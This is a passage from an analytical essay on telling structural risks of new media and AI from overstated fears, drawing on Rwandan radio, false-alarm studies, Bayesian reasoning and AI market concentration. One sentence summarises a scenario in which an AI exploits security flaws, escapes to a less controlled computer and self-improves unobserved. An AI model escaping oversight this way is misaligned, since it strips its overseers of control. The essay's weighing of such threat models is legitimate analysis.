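Other scholars dispute how much RTLM mattered. Danning, in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that a map of radio coverage shows who could have listened, not who did. The criticism is fair because the estimate depends on the map. But if coverage had little to do with listening, it is hard to explain why violence was higher where reception was better. Perhaps flatter land made villages easier both to attack and to broadcast to. Yanagizawa-Drott tried to rule out such explanations, and found that another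 station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect on violence.

The political scientist Scott Straus rejects the usual view that the radio station RTLM was a primary cause of the Rwandan genocide, which he notes in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects* has become the textbook case of hate speech leading to mass killing. He reached this conclusion after examining the station's reach, timing and content and interviewing perpetrators, according to the summary of his research quoted in Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide*. He accepts that RTLM set off some attacks and helped elites to coordinate.

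The two accounts are more compatible than they first appear. If RTLM caused 10% of participation in the genocide, it did enormous harm, but the other 90% would have happened without it. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* adds that such an estimate cannot refute Straus's main argument, that the broadcasts mattered only because violence already surrounded them. RTLM was close to the leaders who organised the killing, and in effect became their voice after they seized the government in April 1994.

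### Are most alleged false alarms really false?

Economists studied Coughlin, the Nazis and RTLM because they were notorious. These cases show that some fears of a new medium were sound, but we can't use them to estimate how common sound fears are. To do that, somebody would have to collect warnings without knowing how they turned out, and nobody seems to have done this for warnings about media.

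The nearest attempt deals with health and the environment. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies in which authorities had ignored early warnings that proved correct. Its editors had also asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite mistake, unnecessary precautions, but received none they thought suitable. Hansen and Tickner therefore looked for examples themselves in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the next volume. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books that criticised excessive regulation.

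Hansen and Tickner counted a case as an authentic false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected danger and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the danger did not exist. Only four of the 88 qualified:

- the swine flu epidemic that American officials expected in 1976
- the sweetener saccharin
- the irradiation of food
- southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease.

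Hansen and Tickner judged that about a third of the 88 cases were real risks. One was acid rain, which damaged some high-elevation forests in the eastern United States, though two of the critical books had called it harmless or nearly so. Hansen and Tickner considered the evidence still uncertain for another third, including the long-term effects of mobile phones. Most of the rest were alarms that regulators never acted on, cases where the critics had defined the risk too narrowly, or cases where reducing one risk had increased another. They concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

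The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) had already criticized an earlier version of this study in *Regulatory False Positives*. He approved of counting false alarms but thought the study's criteria classified risks as real too easily. He objected that it treated regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values, and uncertain statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria could label a danger "real" when nobody had shown any harm, so the study might have found few false alarms even if there were many.

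Cox's objection is strong, and the definition of a false alarm lowers the count further. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is not among the four because regulators never restricted the vaccine. It was plainly a false alarm in the ordinary sense of a warning about a danger that was absent or minor, and it was harmful if it stopped parents from vaccinating their children.

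Four out of 88 also shouldn't be read as the chance that a new warning is false, because the 88 cases came from people looking for exaggerated fears. They are no more typical of warnings in general than the cases in the agency's first volume, which were all warnings that proved right. Even allowing for Cox's doubts, the review shows that critics have sometimes listed real dangers, such as acid rain, as foolish fears.

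The figures don't apply well to the media in any case. Scientists can expose animals to different doses of a chemical and look for tumours, but they can't test in a laboratory what happens to a country when one company controls its news.

### What lists of old fears leave out

Andreessen's argument that every important technology sets off a panic relies on familiar stories. People retell the fear of novels or comics because it now seems funny. Warnings that proved right soon become ordinary knowledge, so nobody thinks of the dangers of asbestos as a scare that came true. If 15 of 100 past warnings look absurd today, the other 85 might all have been sound, or none of them might. A writer who collected only the absurd ones would produce the same list either way, so the length of the list doesn't show how likely the next warning is to be mistaken. A list of only the warnings that were ignored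 and proved right has the same flaw.

Some warnings are hard to judge because people acted on them, which may be why the feared harm never came. Early broadcasting let its owners address a whole country, and many governments limited that power. From 1927 American stations needed a licence that regulators could refuse to renew, and in the 1940s regulators made NBC sell one of its two national networks, which became ABC. Britain entrusted radio to the BBC, a public corporation. After the Second World War the Western Allies rebuilt West German radio as separate regional broadcasters outside direct government control, because they had seen how the Nazis used centralised radio. If no radio owner came to dominate these countries, that may be because the danger was small or because the limits worked.

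This argument is easy to abuse, since anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning prevented the disaster. To be credible, it needs evidence of what happened where the safeguard was missing. The warning about comics fails this test, because youth crime remained a problem after publishers had censored them. The evidence for broadcasting is better. Germany had no safeguard against a government takeover of radio in 1933, and the government took control of it. Italy had no comprehensive law on private national television until 1990, by which time Berlusconi already owned the three biggest commercial channels. Two countries are a small sample, but they make it hard to argue that the limits elsewhere were pointless.

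A response can also come late. *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021), the American Economic Association's interview with Wang, recounts how the American broadcasters' own association ended Coughlin's broadcasts in 1939, three years after he campaigned against Roosevelt in the 1936 election. Wang found that Coughlin's effect on voting persisted after he left the air.

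## What tests separate a structural risk from an overstated fear?

Some alarms about new media were exaggerated and others were sound, so an alarm on its own can't be strong evidence of danger. It is still some evidence if people raise alarms more often about harmful media than about harmless ones. The chance that an alarm is right depends on how much more often they do so and on how common harmful media are.

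### What an alarm proves

In an example with invented figures, 200 of 1,000 new media (20%) do serious harm. People raise the alarm about 180 of those 200 (90%) and 480 of the other 800 (60%). Of the 660 media that people raise the alarm about, 180 do serious harm, so hearing an alarm raises the probability of serious harm from 20% to only about 27%.

Now suppose that researchers make a further finding that would turn up for 50% of harmful media but only 10% of harmless ones. Among the 660, that leaves 90 harmful media and 48 harmless ones, so the probability of harm rises to about 65%. This finding raises the probability far more than the alarm did because it is five times as likely for harmful media as for harmless ones.

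The general rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the harm is real ÷ probability of the evidence if it is not)

The odds of harm start at 200 to 800, or 0.25. The alarm multiplies them by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and the finding multiplies them by 5. The resulting odds are 1.875, a probability of about 65%.

If every important technology sets off a panic, as Andreessen thinks, the alarm multiplies the odds by 1 and the probability stays at 20%. In the original example, we learn more from silence than from alarm. Of the 340 media that nobody worried about, only 20, or about 6%, were harmful.

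Nobody knows the true starting figure for media, and Hansen and Tickner's review of alleged false alarms can't provide one. Taken together, the alarm and the finding would raise a starting figure of 5% to 28%, and one of 50% to 88%. Two people who read the history differently can therefore reasonably reach very different estimates from the same evidence, though it should move both estimates in the same direction.

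### Measuring the threat before calling it a panic

Sceptics usually say that the alarm about AI is out of proportion to the threat. This is a stronger claim than saying alarms are common, and to support it they have to measure both the threat and the fear.

*On the concept of moral panic* (Garland, 2008) describes how the scholar Philip Jenkins set out to debunk the fear of child pornography on the internet, after a decade of arguing that various social menaces were overblown. He found a great deal of such material, much of it worse than he had imagined, and wrote a book to raise public concern.

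Some sociologists think that nobody can measure disproportion, because fear and harm have no common unit. Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, replies with the case of LSD. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey drug commission called it more dangerous than the Vietnam War. A year later the journal *Science* published a report that LSD damaged chromosomes, and a careful refutation in 1971 got much less attention. Goode points out that critics of the concept also describe the fear of LSD as a reasonable response to a real danger, a judgment that requires comparing fear with harm.

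Goode compares dangers with each other. Alcohol could permanently harm unborn children, yet in the 1960s it caused nothing like the outrage that LSD did. This method doesn't need a common unit for harm and fear, only a ranking of each. But it can't show whether people feared LSD too much, alcohol too little, or both.

Garland thinks evidence can settle how common a problem is and even how large a risk is, but not how much people ought to mind. This matters for domination because two people could agree on exactly what a company is able to do to its users and still judge it differently. One, following Pettit, might find that power intolerable, while the other, following Carter and Kramer, might ask how likely the company is to use it. More data would not end their disagreement, but it would stop them from also arguing about the facts.

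### Seven tests

Anyone who wants to measure a structural threat to people's choices can begin with seven questions:

1. Mechanism: by what steps does the technology cause the harm?
2. Ordinary use: does the effect appear in everyday life as well as in the laboratory?
3. Added effect: is it larger than what older media already cause?
4. Control: do a few people or companies decide how the technology works?
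5. Contestability: can people challenge, leave or replace them?
6. Reversibility: could a society undo the change?
7. Feedback: does the harm feed on itself, or does it provoke a correction?

**Mechanism.** Anyone who claims that a technology dominates people should specify which incentive or dependence has changed and who gains power over whom, so that researchers can check each step. Evidence for every step supports the claim, and the claim is weaker if a step is missing or if researchers look for one and don't find it. For example, Yanagizawa-Drott could explain how RTLM affected people who never heard it: its listeners recruited their neighbours. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the most extreme fears, recommends sorting the steps into observed mechanisms, justified extrapolations and speculation. It also warns that evidence that a mechanism exists is not evidence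 that it leads all the way to the feared result, which applies to milder fears too.

**Ordinary use.** A lasting change in behaviour among people who use a medium as they normally would is good evidence of a real effect, while an effect that vanishes outside the laboratory is evidence against one. The votes Fox News won in towns whose cable companies happened to carry it are an example of a lasting change. In a laboratory, people pay attention because they are asked to, and they usually answer questions soon afterwards. At home they skip the message, forget it or hear the other side. Suppose a message moves opinion by 10 points in an experiment, half the effect fades by election day, and the message reaches only a tenth of voters. The average shift among all voters is then half a point.

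Orben proposes a checklist for researchers. They should study one distinctive use of a technology instead of the technology as a whole, and report which people they studied, over what period, and how large the effect was. They should also consider whether the causation runs the other way, which Preston's study of radio did not do.

**Added effect.** People who spend an hour with a new medium usually give up an hour of something else. If the old medium influenced them just as much in the same direction, the new one has changed nothing, however persuasive it looks by itself. Its effect should therefore be compared with that of whatever people would otherwise have read or watched. A new medium may add to the old effect by persuading each person more, by reaching people who were previously too expensive to reach, or by influencing millions of people in one direction when older sources had influenced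 them in several. The fear is less credible if the problem continues unchanged without the medium, as youth crime did after publishers censored the comics.

One test is how many people control what the public sees, rather than how many brands there are. Ten newspapers with one owner count as one source if the owner chooses their editors. The danger is greater if one owner can change what millions of people see without anyone else's agreement, as Hitler could after German radio became a single state system. It is smaller if there are many independent owners with different interests.

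**Contestability.** A right to complain or leave may not work in practice, so it is better to check what happens when people use it. Successful appeals, or customers who leave when the service gets worse, suggest that the power has limits. American broadcasters showed that Father Coughlin's power had limits when they forced him off the air. The fear of unchecked power is more credible if nobody has ever won an appeal, or if people stay with a supplier they distrust because leaving would ruin them. Low rates of leaving are weak evidence by themselves, since satisfied customers also stay.

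**Reversibility.** A system can be contestable without being reversible, as when a household can change its electricity supplier but the country can hardly give up electricity. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, explains that coordination, sunk costs and routine often lock societies into a technology, even when it is not the best one available. His example is railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. Once the track is down, a new gauge would have to be much better to justify relaying it. That lock-in did little harm, so irreversibility alone is no reason for alarm, but it makes an existing harm worse. The signs to look for are rising costs of going back and the loss of the people who knew the old way. A place that did go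 back would be strong evidence that the change is reversible.

One test is feedback, meaning whether a harm strengthens its own causes. Silvio Berlusconi's television channels helped elect him, and in office he could influence television law. Other harms provoke strikes, competitors or new laws that reduce them. Over ten rounds, influence grows about sixfold if each unit becomes 1.2 units in the next round, but shrinks to about a tenth if each unit becomes only 0.8.

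Jedlička complains that two prominent accounts of how people could gradually lose power to AI include only the first kind of feedback, so that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as evidence that people resist. This criticism is fair, but resistance doesn't necessarily reduce the harm, and Jedlička himself says that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. Evidence of opposition should therefore also show that it reduced the harm.

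### How the results combine

Adding the seven results into one score would be a mistake, because the tests measure different things. The questions about mechanism, ordinary use and added effect concern how much a technology changes what people do. Those about control and contestability concern who could interfere with people and who could stop that interference. On Pettit's account, an owner who can interfere with people at will dominates them, even if researchers have not yet detected any effect. A medium whose many owners check one another may have a large effect, and may do serious harm, without dominating anyone.

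The test results also overlap. Suppose that finding few owners and finding low contestability would each multiply the odds of real danger by 3. If the two were unrelated, together they would multiply the odds by 9. But customers usually find it hard to leave a supplier when there are few alternatives, so the second finding adds little to the first, and the combined effect would be closer to 3 than to 9.

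Often nobody will know the answer to one of the questions. Hansen and Tickner complained that in such cases critics had mistaken a lack of evidence of harm for evidence of safety. Proof of safety is rare even for chemicals, and they note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Cox found that their own study made the opposite mistake of treating an uncertain risk as a real one. An unanswered question should leave our estimate of the risk roughly unchanged, unless researchers have searched thoroughly enough that they would probably have found the harm.

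### Other checklists

Goode lists what he calls clues to disproportion, including horror stories that turn out to be false, rare outcomes presented as typical, politicians who want to suspend constitutional guarantees, and words such as "epidemic" and "plague". A journalist can check these quickly, and they fit the LSD scare well. But people also use words like "epidemic" when the threat is real. Apart from the false stories, the clues mostly concern how people talk about a threat, so they are a reason to look harder at the evidence but can't replace it.

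*From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. It contrasts speculative fear with problems that people can observe, test and govern, such as biased results or unclear responsibility. Its requirements of testable claims and measurable thresholds are sound. However, worries about jobs, bias and surveillance appear on both sides of its comparison, and the main difference is whether the speaker also proposes a solution, which doesn't affect the size of the danger. The article also calls the fear of human extinction clearly exaggerated without estimating the risk. And a search for observable failures could miss a structural risk, because such a risk can arise when technology works as intended, as the trains did in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of the railways of 1914.

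*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the economic, material and political conditions on which AI depends. It therefore suggests another list of questions: does an argument consider ownership, infrastructure and regulation, does it simply assume that AI will keep improving, and do the people making it have a financial or political interest in the alarm? The question about ownership overlaps with the tests of control and contestability. The question about motives helps a reader decide how far to trust someone's word, but people with an interest in a conclusion are sometimes right. The bigger weakness is that the list is designed to expose bad arguments and includes no criteria for recognizing a well-founded fear, so someone who used it alone could identify overstated fears but not structural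 risks.

### Could a structural claim ever be proved wrong?

Believers in a structural risk can explain away almost any evidence. They can treat protest as a reaction to domination, and a lack of protest as a sign that domination has made people complacent. If the harm fails to arrive, they can say it is still coming. Bareis and colleagues say nobody can prove or disprove the futures they studied, only judge how plausible they are.

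*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of podcast interviews, found the same dispute between Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone. In its account, Andreessen holds that arguments for existential risk have no testable content, while Yudkowsky describes a specific chain of events in which an AI finds security flaws, escapes to a less controlled computer and improves itself unobserved. A detailed story is better than a vague one because researchers can test its early steps, but they still can't test the ending, since nobody would survive to record the result.

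Claims about domination are easier to test because they mostly concern arrangements that exist now. The claim that no court, regulator or competitor can stop the owner of a news feed is false if a court stops one. A risk can also be real without ever leading to harm. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody still took a risk, and Pettit's slave still has a master in a year when the master does not interfere. A good test should therefore be based on the conditions that create the danger, not only on whether harm has occurred.

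The best test of a claim about the future is a prediction that could fail by a set date. Someone who thinks businesses can't leave their main AI supplier could predict that no more than 5% of its business customers will move to a rival in any year through 2029, even if the rival offers equal quality for 20% less. If such a rival appears and 15% move in one year, the prediction has failed. Sceptics should make predictions that could fail too. Someone who thinks AI can't swing elections could predict that no experiment with at least 20,000 voters in a real campaign will find an effect above one percentage point by the end of 2029. These thresholds are only illustrations, but the two sides must expect different results. "More people will use AI" is a useless prediction because both sides expect it, so the odds would barely change if it came true.

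One failed prediction doesn't necessarily refute a theory, but its supporters should say in advance how much a failure would lower their confidence. If they can't name any result that would lower it, the objection that their theory is untestable holds.

### Would the evidence come too late?

The philosopher David Collingridge argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects become obvious, society has adapted to it and control has become "very difficult, expensive and slow". Orben uses this argument to explain why regulators can rarely wait for firm evidence. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that gradual disempowerment may consist of losses of control too subtle to notice until people have already given up their authority.

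The argument is strong, but people can use it to defend any fear. In 1989 an editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* told doctors not to play down television's effect on children just because the research lacked straightforward, statistically valid results, and someone could have said the same about comics.

Several of the seven questions don't require evidence from a whole population. Ownership records show who controls a technology, contracts show how hard it is to leave, and laws show who can overrule the owner, all before anyone has measured a change in votes. In late 1932, such evidence would have given warning about German radio. Other questions do need data over time, so researchers should start measuring early, while there are still people and offices that don't use the technology to compare with. The article on military AI recommends such repeated measurement, along with a search for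 the thresholds beyond which people could no longer regain their influence. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are flexible and easy to correct, which makes it less risky to act before all the answers are in.

### "This time is different"

In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, the director of the Child Study Association of America, wrote that radio was worse than earlier media because "no locks will keep this intruder out". In the same article she observed that films, the telephone, sensational newspapers and cheap paperbacks had each raised similar fears among parents. Evidently a person can recognize this pattern and still believe that the latest case is an exception.

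Gruenberg was right that radio differed from the cinema, since children could listen without leaving the house, but she had no measurement of how much more harm this difference would do. The test of added effect requires that measurement. Someone who thinks AI is unlike earlier media because it can answer each person individually should predict how much more it would persuade people than a canvasser at the door, and then test the prediction in an experiment.

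"It is the same as always" is also a prediction and can be wrong, as it would have been in Germany once radio began to carry politics.

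## How concentrated is control over AI and the information it supplies?

When a voter asks an AI assistant about a candidate's housing policy, several companies contribute to the answer. One designed the chips, another may own the data centre, a third may have trained the model, and a fourth may own the assistant. Control could be concentrated in chip design but not in assistants, or the reverse, so concentration has to be measured separately at each layer.

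### From chips to search answers

The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* gives estimates by the research group Epoch AI for the computing power that the major designers shipped between April and June 2026. Nvidia's chips made up 62.5% of the total, followed by those of Google (25.4%), Amazon (4.6%), AMD (4.1%) and the Chinese company Huawei (3.2%). Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* works from revenue, prices and press reports, and most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Even if Nvidia's figure were too high by that factor and Google's too low by the same factor, Nvidia would still be slightly ahead.

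Economists often summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10², or 1,000. For AI chips the sum is:

62.5² + 25.4² + 4.6² + 4.1² + 3.2² ≈ 3,906 + 645 + 21 + 17 + 10 ≈ 4,600

The 2023 American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of companies' squared market shares, exceeds 1,800. Nvidia alone accounts for most of the index for AI processors, because squaring gives large companies extra weight. The index may still understate customers' dependence, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors and also supplies its rivals. A customer who left Nvidia for AMD would probably still depend on TSMC.

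Cloud computing, the renting of computers in someone else's data centre, is much less concentrated. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) reports Synergy Research Group's figures for July to September 2026, when Amazon had 26% of the market by revenue, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. The HHI is about 1,350 when the smaller suppliers listed in ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) are included. This is only a rough guide to AI, because AI services bring in about a third of the revenue and the rest comes from ordinary business such as storing files. Epoch AI estimated that Google owned the most computing power in AI chips at the end of 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also in the top four.

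Market shares are harder to calculate for frontier models, the most capable ones at any time, because many businesses pay for several. The payments company Ramp tracks which AI services 85,000 of its customers buy. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), OpenAI long led this count, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, caught up in the first half of 2026 and now sells to 45% of the sample. Ramp's customers may not be typical businesses.

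How concentrated the use of assistants is depends heavily on what one counts. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) uses estimates of website visits by the analytics company Similarweb. ChatGPT's share fell from 71.8% in October 2025 to 56.4% in September 2026, while Google's Gemini rose from 13.6% to 25.0% and Claude from 2.3% to 9.6%. These shares imply that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, fell from about 5,400 to 3,900 in eleven months. ChatGPT did not lose visitors in 2026, but its rivals grew faster. Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable* explains that Similarweb extrapolates from a panel of users, data from internet providers and other sources rather than counting every visit.

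Website visits leave out phone apps, which account for 83% of ChatGPT use, according to the marketing agency Graphite. *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports that when Graphite included apps, again using Similarweb's data, ChatGPT's share of AI assistant traffic was 81.4%. Counting people instead of visits gives a third result.

| Assistant | Website visits, September 2026 | Website and app visits, July to September 2026 | Users |
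|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.4% | 81.4% | 1.2 billion a week |
| Gemini | 25.0% | 5% | about 1 billion |
| Claude | 9.6% | 6.8% | unknown, probably far fewer |
| DeepSeek | 3.4% | 4% | unknown |
| Meta AI | not listed | not listed | about 1 billion |

People can cite the 81% as evidence that ChatGPT is close to a monopoly, or the numbers of users as evidence of healthy competition. Both rankings of visits omit Meta AI and any use of assistants inside other products, such as Microsoft's Copilot in Word. User counts give the same weight to a person who asked one question and a person who asks fifty a day.

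Search is an older case of concentration. In 2024 an American federal court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in it. Google now puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its links. Graphite found them on 62% of American searches. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) reports a Similarweb estimate from July of nearly 40%. The two estimates may rest on different samples of searches. Even by the lower one, a single company supplies the first answer in a large share of American searches.

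Google also operates in all of these layers. It designs chips, rents out computers, trains models, runs an assistant and owns the leading search engine. Anthropic competes with Google's Gemini but leases Google's chips. An HHI for each layer treats Google as five separate companies, so it doesn't measure any power Google might gain from supplying its competitors.

### Why market share is a poor measure of power over opinion

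Competition authorities use the HHI mainly to judge whether companies could raise prices. The economist Andrea Prat used American media to show that influence over voters is a separate question. *Media Power* (Prat, 2015) cites HHIs of 545 for radio, 253 for television stations and 191 for daily newspapers, all far below the 1,500 under which the Department of Justice then considered an industry unconcentrated. Yet a well-known book used market shares to argue that five companies dominated the American media.

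Prat thinks both sides defined the market badly. A newspaper and a television channel hardly compete on price, so competition authorities put them in separate markets, but someone who owns both can give the same voter the same slanted story twice. Television markets also consist mostly of entertainment, and a merger between two film channels has little effect on political news.

Prat therefore starts with the individual voter. He divides her attention equally among the news sources she follows, unless there are data on how long she spends with each. If she follows four, each gets a quarter. A source's attention share, *a*, is the average of its shares across all voters. He defines a source's power as the largest lead it could wipe out by slanting its reports.

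Suppose candidate B would win a share *s* of the votes if all reporting were fair, and a source with attention share *a* campaigns for candidate A. In the worst case it wins over that share of the voters, including B's supporters among them, and B is left with (1 − a)s. The election is tied when:

(1 − a)s = 1/2, so s = 1/(2(1 − a))

B's lead under fair reporting would have been s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. Substituting for *s* gives:

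power = a/(1 − a)

*Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, Prat's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, applies attention shares to an imaginary country of 20 million people. Two television channels each have 10 million viewers, so their market shares are equal. The first channel's viewers follow no other news. Half of the second channel's viewers also read a newspaper, and the other half use three other sources.

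The first channel has all the attention of half the country, so its attention share is 50%. The second has half the attention of one quarter of the country and a quarter of the attention of another quarter, so its share is 12.5% + 6.25%, or 18.75%. Prat's formula gives the first channel a power of 0.5/0.5, or 100 points, so in the worst case it could force a tie against a candidate everyone would otherwise have supported. The second could overcome a lead of 0.1875/0.8125, or about 23 points, which would turn a race of 61.5% to 38.5% into a tie.

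Few audiences are that gullible. Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, extend the formula to a country where only a share *v* of voters are naive, meaning that they take the news at face value, while the rest see through the slant or switch to another source:

power = va/(1 − va)

If a quarter of voters are naive, the first channel's power falls from 100 points to 14 and the second's from 23 to 5. Both are still large enough to decide many elections.

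The index is an upper limit on influence because it assumes that voters are completely gullible, that the owner cares only about winning, and that rivals don't respond. Prat applied it to American surveys from 2012 and found that News Corp, which then owned Fox News, could in theory have overcome a 22-point lead. When he replaced complete gullibility with the measured effect of Fox News on votes, the estimated power of the big media companies fell by roughly a factor of ten. News Corp still had a 9% chance of swinging a presidential election.

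British regulators have used attention shares to assess a media merger. In 2017 Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox tried to buy the broadcaster Sky, and the European Commission found no threat to competition. The British competition authority then examined the purchase's effect on news. Sky had about 6% of the country's attention and Murdoch's newspapers about 3%. The authority recommended allowing the purchase only if Fox gave up Sky News, but Fox never completed the deal.

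### How much news comes from AI?

To apply Prat's measure to AI, we need to know how people get their news. The Reuters Institute (2026) at the University of Oxford used a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its report. The share who use chatbots for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to the chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1% call them their main source of news. Use is highest among the youngest respondents, at 17%, compared with 5% among the oldest. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe.

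A rough calculation shows that this implies little power so far. If the 1% use nothing but chatbots, and the other 9% use a chatbot as one of four equal sources, all chatbots together have an attention share of 1% + 9%/4, or 3.25%. Even if one owner controlled them all and every user believed them, that owner could overcome a lead of only about 3.4 points. By comparison, in Kennedy and Prat's survey of 36 countries from 2017, the largest media organisation in the average country had an attention share of about 12%, and the BBC had 34% in Britain.

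This may understate the role of AI. The calculation omits the AI summaries in search results, although Google restricts them for breaking news. It also omits the AI that ranks posts on social media and video networks. The Reuters Institute found that these networks have become the most widely used route to news, ahead of television. A social network's owner decides which stories people see first, even though it doesn't write them. But Prat advises extreme caution in comparing Facebook's attention share with a newspaper's, because users and their friends also affect what appears.

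Chatbots can also affect how much people trust other sources. A third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable. If a chatbot tells a reader to distrust a newspaper, the newspaper may lose influence even if the reader spends just as much time on it and its share of attention stays the same.

People can check a chatbot's answers by following its links. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through to news sources from chatbots, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. The chatbot figure was 1% in Britain, 3% in Spain, 4% in Argentina and 8% in South Korea. These percentages include people who never use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents across the 27 markets use them for news, so roughly four in ten of those users say they regularly click through. That seems high, because only 6.8% of American ChatGPT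 answers contained an outside link in May 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. Answers about news may contain more links than other answers, or people may exaggerate how often they check.

### The case that concentration is dangerous

Low use of AI for news today would be little comfort if control over AI tended to concentrate further. In *The Market Power of Technology* (2023), the economist Mordecai Kurz argues that innovation tends to produce lasting market power. A company with better technology uses its profits to stay ahead and to buy young rivals before they become dangerous. In his view, competition doesn't correct this by itself, and the resulting wealth gives owners political influence that they can use against stricter laws. This process would pass the feedback test, since market power would strengthen its own causes.

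The cost of competing in AI supports part of Kurz's argument. Understanding AI reports that five technology companies made $230 billion in capital investments between July and September 2026. In the first nine months of the year, OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors and Anthropic raised $95 billion. Few newcomers could raise that much. However, OpenAI and Anthropic were newcomers a few years ago, when Google had every advantage Kurz describes.

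Konstantinos Komaitis, who writes on internet policy, is more worried about technical design. The internet's protocols, the shared rules by which computers exchange data, have no owner. Even after a few platforms captured most of the traffic, people could set up their own websites without anyone's permission. Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, argues that the most powerful AI systems offer no such alternative, because they need enormous computing power and private data, and the company at the centre decides how they behave. He puts the probability that AI will, on balance, help democracy at "effectively zero".

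Komaitis's contrast with the internet is useful because it shows what would make AI contestable. The estimate of zero goes much further than his argument. It assumes that AI will stay closed and central, but he mentions open models that people can run and modify on their own computers. He calls them exceptions, so his case depends on how rare and weak they are.

Concentration of control also depends on who can overrule the people at the centre, as Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public illustrates. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026), an article in Fortune, describes how the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost every other matter, a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote, so the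 founders would win even if every other shareholder voted against them. They can give away their own stock and keep this vote, which ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

The trust is a check on the founders because it can choose directors who disagree with them. It might also resist investors who wanted to sacrifice safety for profit. But Claude's users have no say in choosing the trustees. On Pettit's account, people escape domination only if they can control or invoke the check themselves. Claude's users can do that only through the law or by switching to another assistant. The same holds for companies with ordinary share structures, since their shareholders are not their users either. A small group with this kind of control might also use it to seek political power, a more extreme danger than slanted answers.

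### The case that competition is working

Users have been leaving ChatGPT, or at least using other assistants as well, and its share of website visits fell by 15 percentage points in under a year. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and Claude then rose to first place in Apple's American app store. Advertising may have helped, but the episode suggests that some people choose an assistant partly by how its owner behaves. People can also use more than one source. Constantin reports that 95% of ChatGPT's users also use Google, and in Prat's terms a second source reduces the attention share of the first.

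The lead changes more often among models than among assistants. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI among Ramp's customers, whereas ChatGPT has stayed first in every monthly ranking of website visits that Infobae and Xataka cite. The best Chinese models are also close behind the best American ones. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentator's compilation, gives scores from Arena, a website where people compare two answers and choose the better one. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model had 1,464. On Arena's scale, that 39-point gap means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. Heffernan also cites an estimate that the United States leads by about six and a half months in overall capabilities.

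Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A company that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't need to worry that the maker will raise the price, cut off access or quietly change the answers. This is much closer to the escape route that Komaitis values in the internet, and American companies are taking it. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that both start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the examples.

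The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work. Their alarm is good evidence that the models are a serious alternative, since few politicians would try to stop companies from using models that didn't work. But open weights are a weaker protection for the future, because a Chinese laboratory that can't recall a published model can still withhold the next one. Users also need chips to run the models.

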